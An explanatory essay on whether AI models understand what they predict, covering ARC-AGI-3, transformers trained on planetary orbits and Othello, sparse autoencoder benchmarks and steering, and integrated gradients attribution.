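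Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, by deciding for itself what to write down.

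### Whether success is all there is to understanding

One response is that understanding a subject just means succeeding at it broadly and reliably. People judge one another this way. A teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions because the pupil can add them, compare them and divide a cake fairly, without examining how the pupil's brain works. If a model could do everything that a person who understands a subject can do, it would be hard to say what the model lacked.

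Much of the evidence against models consists of failures, which fits the view that the original tests were too narrow. In the formal argument of Mancoridis and colleagues, a model understands a concept if its interpretation, *f*, matches the correct one, *c*, for every relevant piece of text. Claude's rule about the second smallest value is a poor substitute for the concept "the middle colour" because it would give wrong answers if the colours had different numbers.

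A harder case is an unintended rule that rarely or never fails. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini had to decide which magenta cells to erase. Its rule was to erase those next to a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this rule as a stand-in for containment. But on a grid, being connected to the edge through empty cells is almost the same as being outside a closed shape. Someone who equates understanding with success could reasonably say that Gemini understood the puzzle. A critic could ask whether Gemini would also know that a letter is inside an open envelope, but that is another task, and Gemini might succeed at it too.

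A machine that stored the right answer to every possible question would always succeed, yet most people would deny that it understood anything. Defenders of the success view can reply to this familiar objection that nobody could build such a machine, because there are too many questions, and that a system which reliably solves new problems must have found some structure in them. That is a good reply for real systems, but no evaluator can test every case, so how a model reaches its answers is still useful evidence about untested cases.

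Defenders also need to say under what conditions success counts, because a model can understand a concept and still fail for another reason. For example, o3 sometimes found the right rule for an image but couldn't draw the grid. Similarly, the lower of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores understates its understanding if losing its earlier reasoning only kept it from using what it understood. But if choosing what to remember is part of the ability, as ARC Prize believes, the lower score reflects a real weakness.

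The success view still requires tests well beyond the original task, since a model can predict the paths of planets accurately but fail to work out the force that moves them.

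## Accurate orbit predictions and the law of gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two foci. His rules predicted where a planet would be, but they didn't explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later found a law of gravity that explains Kepler's ellipses as well as tides and falling apples. Some researchers hope that a neural network trained only to predict will also learn the laws behind the patterns in its data. If this always happened, accurate predictions would show that a model had learned what is true of the world.

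### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this hope with simulated planets. They generated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and calculated the orbits from Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to continue lists of positions from these orbits. The transformer had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It received only positions and the time between them, not masses, speeds or forces.

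The researchers turned each position into symbols, so that predicting it became like predicting the next word in a text. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol. Each coordinate covered 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide.

They measured accuracy with R², which compares the prediction errors with how much the positions vary:

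R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average position).

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. On solar systems it had not seen in training, the network scored above 0.9999. Its typical error was less than 1% of a planet's typical distance from the average position, because √(1 − 0.9999) = 0.01.

A high R² is easier to reach here than it sounds, because a planet moves only a little between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured around each orbit's own average. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's for the next position and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

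### How the inductive bias probe works

To find out how the network made accurate predictions, Vafa and colleagues studied how it learned new tasks. A small set of examples doesn't determine the answer for every other case, so a learner has to fill the gaps. Its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in one way rather than another. A physicist who learns a few facts about a new planet will use mass, distance and speed to infer others. If the network relies on these quantities too, it should make similar inferences from new facts.

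The test begins with a proposed world model, which specifies the state behind each input, meaning everything about the situation that matters. The inductive bias probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. In the simplest version, they toss a coin for each state to decide whether its answer is 0 or 1.
2. They retrain a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
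3. Each copy answers for inputs that were not in its dataset.
4. The researchers check whether the copies treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently.

Let *m*(*x*) be a retrained copy's answer to input *x*. When the number of states is finite, two scores summarise the result:

R-IB = probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when *x* and *y* have the same state,

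D-IB = 1 − probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when *x* and *y* have different states.

R-IB measures how well the network respects states, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them. Both are probabilities, averaged over pairs of inputs and over all the retrained copies.

One of the paper's simpler tasks involves movement along a line, and a small version of it shows how the scores work. A walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The state is the walker's current position. Take four inputs:

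- A is "right", which ends at position 2.
- B is "stay, right", which also ends at position 2.
- C is "stay, right, right", which ends at position 3.
- D is "stay, stay, right, right", which also ends at position 3.

Two coin tosses can assign 0 or 1 to each of the two positions in four ways, so suppose there are four retrained copies, one for each assignment. The table shows the answers of a network that relies on position and of one that relies on the first move.

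| Coin tosses (position 2, position 3) | A, B, C, D by position | A, B, C, D by first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The network that goes by position always gives A and B the same answer, and C and D the same answer, so its R-IB is 1. When two inputs have different states, it gives them different answers half the time, so its D-IB is 0.5. That is the best possible score, because two coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that a perfect network gets 1 on both.

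The network that relies on the first move separates A from B in two of the four copies. It treats same-state inputs alike in 6 of 8 comparisons, so its R-IB is 0.75. It never separates B from C or D, so it separates different states in only 4 of 16 comparisons, and its D-IB is 0.25.

Both scores are necessary. A network that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0.

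### Five samples and five laws of gravity

Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so the orbit version of the probe tests similar states instead of identical ones. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. They compared the retrained copies with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

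This version depends on more choices than the coin-toss version. A network that described orbits by the size and shape of their ellipses might have equivalent information but still have difficulty learning weighted sums of Newton's quantities. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's description than that it has no good description.

The researchers also tested force directly. Newton's law gives the pull between a planet and its star as

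*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After retraining on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the force on it can't be calculated from positions alone. But the training data included two observations from every test system, enough to determine the effect of the masses, so the network only had to account for distance. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. They called these samples galaxies.

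The search found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which uses the planet's mass but not the star's mass or the distance. Three of the five left out distance. When the researchers gave the oracle the same task, the search recovered the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Their result is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network contains several laws of its own. The five "galaxies" were random samples of 1,000 points from one test set, and all the predictions came from one retrained network. Symbolic regression often returns different formulas for different samples when no short formula fits well.

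### Enough of an Othello board

The same researchers tested networks trained to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The training data consisted only of lists of moves from 20 million games. The networks' top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time. Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so this might suggest that the networks represent the whole board.

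Their scores on the probe were much less impressive. The transformer had an R-IB of 0.703 and a D-IB of 0.624, where 1 is perfect. An identical transformer that was not trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so by this measure the training had not helped.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were tracking only what they needed to identify legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. In the probe, the transformer's D-IB was also lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards with different legal moves (0.625), which means it was more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves.

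Other evidence suggests that Othello networks do represent the full board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity without changing the network. The probe identified the contents of each square with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the part of the activity that the probe relied on and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options.

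These findings are compatible, because a network can contain information about the board without using it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues also found that training on Othello helped with some new tasks. After retraining to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without earlier Othello training. This difference could not have been predicted from the probe's scores for the two transformers.

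### How coordinates and context change what a transformer learns

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attributed the orbit network's failure to two design choices: how the original researchers had encoded positions and how many past positions the network could see.

When each of the 7,000 bins has its own symbol, the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the original network and tried to recover each bin's coordinate from the numbers that represented it. The best weighted sum of those numbers reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The researchers argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

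This is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The same network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have handled distances well enough to do that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated calculation than a weighted sum might recover a better map.

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than symbols. A network forecasting many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better forecasts than symbols at every amount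 of training data they tried.

The new network still didn't learn Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only approximately (about 0.9). The network appeared to predict as Kepler did, by finding the ellipse and continuing along it.

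They then limited the network to two past positions. Over a short time Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + *a* Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration caused by the star's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the star. Two positions give the network less to fit an ellipse to, but they are enough for this calculation if it can work out the pull. With this limit, the R² for force rose to about 0.999, while the ellipse became harder to read, at about 0.9.

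The experiment shows that transformers can form an accurate representation of force. But Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so they haven't shown that their network would use this representation when it learned something new.

Their task was also easier than the original. The star's pull had the same strength in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues gave their stars different masses, so the network would need at least three positions, because it can't work out from two how sharply the path is bending. Someone studying an unknown law might not know how many positions to allow, although physicists commonly assume that the immediate past is enough.

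With its longer context, the network that fitted ellipses made better forecasts than the one that represented force, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to errors than a calculation from two. A researcher who chose between them by accuracy would therefore have rejected the network that represented force.

### Whether retraining erased the physics

A second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), argues that the test itself, retraining a network to predict force, can destroy what the network had already learned. The team repeated the orbit experiment and compared a retrained network with a linear probe on the unchanged one. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network's. A linear probe on the raw positions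 reached only 0.45, so the unchanged network's processing had made force easier for a linear probe to predict.

Internò and colleagues also found that retraining had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They attribute this to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the larger force test less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of many masses there.

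The evidence that the unchanged network contains Newton's law is weaker than the correlation suggests. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions produced several candidate formulas, and the preferred one was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover sine expression. The 0.1/*r*² term resembles Newton's law but includes neither mass. In a test on the real solar system, the correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

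Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated star explosions badly. The correlation with the true energy was about 0.2 for a linear probe and 0.71 after full retraining, which suggests that the network learned about energy during the test.

The disagreement is partly about which claim the test should support. A linear probe tests whether information about force is present in the network, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses that information when it learns a new task. A scientist who plans to retrain the network for other problems needs the information to remain after retraining, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found would matter to her even if retraining caused it.

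### Better forecasts without better physics

In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the physics while keeping the symbols. They trained similar transformers on 100,000 orbits, compared with the original 10 million, then retrained them to predict force from 25 examples per orbit. They measured how well the predicted force directions agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement on average. The plain network scored 0.337.

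Another network scored 0.544. It predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and an extra training task encouraged its internal activity to change consistently as the planet moved. The improvement suggests that symbols don't completely prevent a network from learning about force, though 0.544 is still far from Newton's law and comes from a single training run.

A network's orbit forecasts can become more accurate but less physically consistent. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, its distance from the star and its sideways speed, and it stays constant along a real orbit. Christou and colleagues added a component to one network to compare the positions and movements of the bodies. The network's average squared position error fell from 0.203 to 0.063, but its angular momentum drifted more, by 0.61 instead of 0.45 on their scale, which the position error alone would not have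 shown.

### When an accurate prediction supports a law

The network that fitted ellipses had still learned something true, because a single planet orbiting a star does follow an ellipse. Liu and colleagues are a little unfair to Kepler when they call him a curve-fitter. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) usefully distinguishes two versions of an imaginary machine from Kepler's time. One draws smooth curves through the recorded positions of Mars, while the other derives those positions from a compact geometric model. Kepler did the second, and a network that represents the dimensions of an ellipse has done at least some of it.

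Defenders of prediction can reply that the tests were too easy. Under Newton's laws, the planet would continue in a straight line if the star suddenly vanished, but a network that only continued ellipses would still predict an ellipse. A heavy second planet would pull the first one off its ellipse. Accurate predictions in these cases would be good evidence that a network had found more than ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect a network based on force to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and didn't test it.

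The original test orbits couldn't separate the two explanations, because the simulated planets never pulled on one another. Suppose a researcher is unsure whether a network uses force or ellipses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, says to multiply the odds by

(probability of the test result if the network uses force) / (probability of the result if it uses ellipses).

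Either method could produce an R² above 0.9999 on ordinary orbits. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change.

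## Scores for how well researchers understand a model

A linear probe can reveal whether a network's activity contains information about a concept such as force, but a researcher has to think of the concept first. Nobody could list every concept worth looking for in a language model, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to name. A high score for an autoencoder may seem to show that people understand the model better, regardless of what the model itself understands.

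### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers learn little from reading the numbers one at a time, because a single number often rises for several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in a list by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list. Each list would then be the sum of the patterns for the few concepts present.

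A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this addition. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by that feature's pattern and adds the results to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise the average of

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times ‖*z*‖₁, the sum of the features' strengths. Suppose three features of strength 1 leave a squared error of 0.5, while ten leave 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 1.1, so training favours three features. If λ is 0.01, they are 0.53 and 0.20, so it favours ten. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly, such as TopK, which keeps only the strongest few for each input.

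The formula does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that if a few patterns at a time can accurately reconstruct the activations, the model itself uses those patterns.

### What the usual scores measure

Explained variance is the R² of the reconstruction. Vafa and colleagues used the same measure for orbit predictions. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction that is always the average of the activations scores 0.

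Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active features per input. Allowing more active features generally improves the reconstruction but gives people more to interpret.

Automated ratings measure how easily features can be named. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 passages that strongly activated the feature and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The rating is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. A rating of 0.9 shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the model being studied uses the feature.

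### Accurate reconstructions from the wrong features

No one has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a list of their own. They chose 3,200 random patterns of 100 numbers each and added about 20 of them together to make each example. They then trained four autoencoder designs, configuring each with the correct number of patterns and the number to use at a time.

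In the more realistic version, some patterns were much more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true patterns, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common patterns and missed nearly all the rare ones.

How often patterns appear explains part of this result. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 9% of patterns account for about 59% of all activity, while the rarest appear about once in 300,000 examples. An autoencoder therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring rare patterns, but a researcher might care about a rare pattern, such as one that appears only when a model is about to lie.

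In the other version of the experiment, every pattern was equally common, so frequency can't explain the results. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the patterns. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the patterns, so the task was possible, but it showed no comparable advantage on real models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

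Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare ordinary autoencoders with three baselines, each with a partly random component. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting patterns throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder's patterns can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each feature. The rest of each autoencoder trains as usual.

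The researchers added two tests of usefulness. In sparse probing, they choose the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then measure how accurately that feature classifies new texts, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In causal editing, they replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second.

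The table gives average results over three runs for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on automated ratings, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

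Training can also move the soft-frozen decoder's random patterns substantially toward the true ones. In 2,304 dimensions, a random pattern is almost perpendicular to any particular true one. A pattern that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with the true pattern, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity with the start to 0.95, a pattern could reach only about 0.31 with the true one, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

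Some of the scores are close because the test is weak. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the targeted fact about Paris but would preserve every other fact. In Llama 3 8B, the editing test barely distinguished the fully trained autoencoder, which scored 0.527, from a frozen one that scored 0.485 despite having an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing accuracy.

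Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. The baselines show what an autoencoder can score without learning all its parts, so only the margin above them is evidence of anything more.

### Named features in a model that has learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train an ordinary autoencoder on the result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every parameter with random noise, keeping only the average size and spread of the trained values. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and test the descriptions.

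In the largest model, the ratings for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so the same word got different numbers every time. The control's ratings were close to chance.

The control suggests that the randomised models did so well because even a random network responds to a given word fairly consistently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active for "Tuesday", and a language model can describe it correctly. But the feature comes from the text and the network's structure, not from anything the network learned, so a high average rating is weak evidence that researchers have found out how a trained model works.

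The experiment doesn't show that trained models contain only features like this. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and found that the spread increased in the later layers of trained models but not in those of randomised ones. This fits with trained models forming more abstract concepts in their later layers, though a feature can also respond to many words without representing anything abstract. The ratings also separated trained models from randomised ones better when the models were small.

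### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers often choose between autoencoder designs using SAEBench, a collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of the tests by repeating each one on the same autoencoder, tracking scores as autoencoders trained, and comparing some of the tests with known features in artificial data.

Two tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the features most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the other categories are still recognised.

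When either test switched off 500 features, the autoencoder's score fell during training, which would suggest that training made it worse. On the artificial data, Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features. At the usual setting of 10 features, the bias-removal test ranked this perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other test's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well autoencoders recovered the true features.

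Sparse probing did better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But on the simplest tasks, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their patterns and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version of the test that uses 113 real datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable of the six.

Most practical decisions involve small changes to one design. Chanin trained four variants of the same design three times each and found that only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. These scores are repeatable, but that doesn't make them valid evidence that the features are right, because a score can be wrong in the same way every time.

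The tests also give largely unrelated rankings when the autoencoders are similar. The average correlation between rankings from different tests was 0.44 for very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for the four similar variants. This is weak convergent validity, but the variants may have been almost equally good, which would leave little difference for the tests to detect.

Automated ratings varied by only about 0.5% between runs. Chanin couldn't check them against the artificial data, because a feature made of random numbers has no meaning to describe. The comparisons between variants used one language model, so the results might differ for other models.

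### Whether nameable features steer a model better

Researchers can also use features to steer a model by adding a feature's pattern to the activations while the model generates text. If they strengthen a "cake" feature and ask the model what its favourite food is, it should answer that it is cake and explain why in a sensible sentence. If naming a feature shows that people understand what it does, autoencoders with more nameable features should work better for steering.

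*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this question with 90 autoencoders, covering five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models. A language model gave each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so an answer that repeats "cake" and ignores the question scores zero.

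They then compared every pair of autoencoders using Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs).

The rank correlation between how nameable an autoencoder's features were and how well it steered was 0.298 (confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means that the autoencoder with more nameable features steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, but not clear among those with the most active features.

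Many features hardly affect what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues looked for the ones that most changed its confidence in the next word. Choosing these raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The correlation with nameability fell to 0.082, not significantly different from zero. The researchers kept the best-scoring group of features for each autoencoder, and luck in that choice could have weakened the correlation.

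The comparison was between autoencoders, so a researcher choosing among one autoencoder's features might do better with those that are easy to name. Wang and colleagues still consider the descriptions valuable for tasks such as filtering data, but they advise against using the automated rating to choose an autoencoder for steering.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Another obvious way to make a model talk about cake is to prompt it to. *AxBench* (2025), which introduced the steering test that Wang and colleagues used, found that simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders, and that prompting worked best.

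Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this happened partly because the features were poorly chosen and labeled. They matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept those that seemed able to influence the model's output, and chose a suitable steering strength for each. Their autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes relatively little compute, but trailed prompting.

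Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, because developers train models to follow instructions. That would matter for judging how well autoencoders capture concepts, but not for someone who just wants text about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each run, so it shows that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs.

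*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The Google DeepMind team expected autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of request, because a detector based on a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They tested the detectors on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that had not appeared in training.

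Detectors that used several autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did worse on new ones, while linear probes on the ordinary activations were nearly perfect even on the new requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested classifiers under four other difficult conditions, including scarce data and incorrect labels. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

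Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who helped develop the method behind SAEBench's bias-removal test, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder, with every concept identified and nothing missing, might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from people's. An autoencoder that faithfully recovered the model's concept would then match people's labels less well than a probe trained on those labels.

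These are good reasons not to treat classification as a direct test of whether the features are true, but they don't help somebody who needs a working detector. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a close second would have been encouraging, but that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. The team reduced its work on autoencoders because of this experiment, similar results elsewhere and known flaws in the features, though it still expected the method to be useful in some situations.

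### Using features to find something new

Prompts and linear probes need somebody to specify the concept in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is already specified, and that autoencoders are more useful when researchers are trying to discover the concept. For example, a hospital might want to find out what its prediction model has learned from patients' records, but not know what to look for.

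The DeepMind team had one such success. Its harmful and harmless training requests came from different datasets, and autoencoder features quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between them, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. A detector could have scored well by looking for brackets. The team removed the differences before its main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from what the team had learned from the autoencoder.

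An autoencoder can lead to a discovery like this without finding every concept or always being right. Once somebody suspects the brackets, they can count them in both datasets, so a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. This requires much less of the autoencoder than the complete account of a model's concepts that many researchers originally hoped for.

The team thinks that with more time, it could plausibly have found the formatting differences without an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that simpler methods had similar success at finding accidental correlations. The example therefore shows that autoencoders can produce useful leads, but not that they do this better than other methods.

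Marks thinks that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in dealing with known problems that no data isolates. Suppose every doctor in a dataset is a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier trained on it may rely on gender, and the data contain no female doctors to correct it. A person who reads the feature descriptions can find and remove the features about gender. Marks and his colleagues succeeded at this with short biographies, but he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well there. That makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder cases, where no list of words would remove the bias.

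## Explanations that score as complete

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to name a model's features, but naming features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Other methods try to explain this by dividing the credit for an answer among the inputs, or by finding the parts of the model that produce it. Researchers call some of these explanations complete, but they use the word in technical senses that are narrower than the everyday one. An explanation can be complete in a technical sense and still leave out what a user most needs to know.

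### Credits that add up

An attribution method gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a popular one called integrated gradients. The user first chooses a reference input, such as an all-black image, and the method follows a straight line from the reference input *x*′ to the real input *x*. At each point on the line it measures the gradient for each input, which is how fast the output *F* would change if that input changed slightly. Then

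credit for input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) × (average gradient for input *i* along the line).

These credits always satisfy

sum of credits = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′),

and this property is what researchers mean when they call an attribution method complete.

The gradient at the real input doesn't have this property. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a check that the accounting is fairly comprehensive, which is useful when the size of the output matters, as with an insurance premium.

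Two complete methods can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, min(*x*₁, *x*₂). Its output rises from 0 at the reference input (0, 0) to 1 at the real input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, *x*₁ is the smaller input, so only *x*₁ affects the output. Integrated gradients therefore gives *x*₁ a credit of 1 and *x*₂ a credit of 0.

Another method, Shapley–Shubik, raises the inputs one at a time and averages over every order. The output stays at 0 until the second input rises, so that input gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ ½ each. Both methods' credits add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. They tried to show that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023),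 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to these claims.

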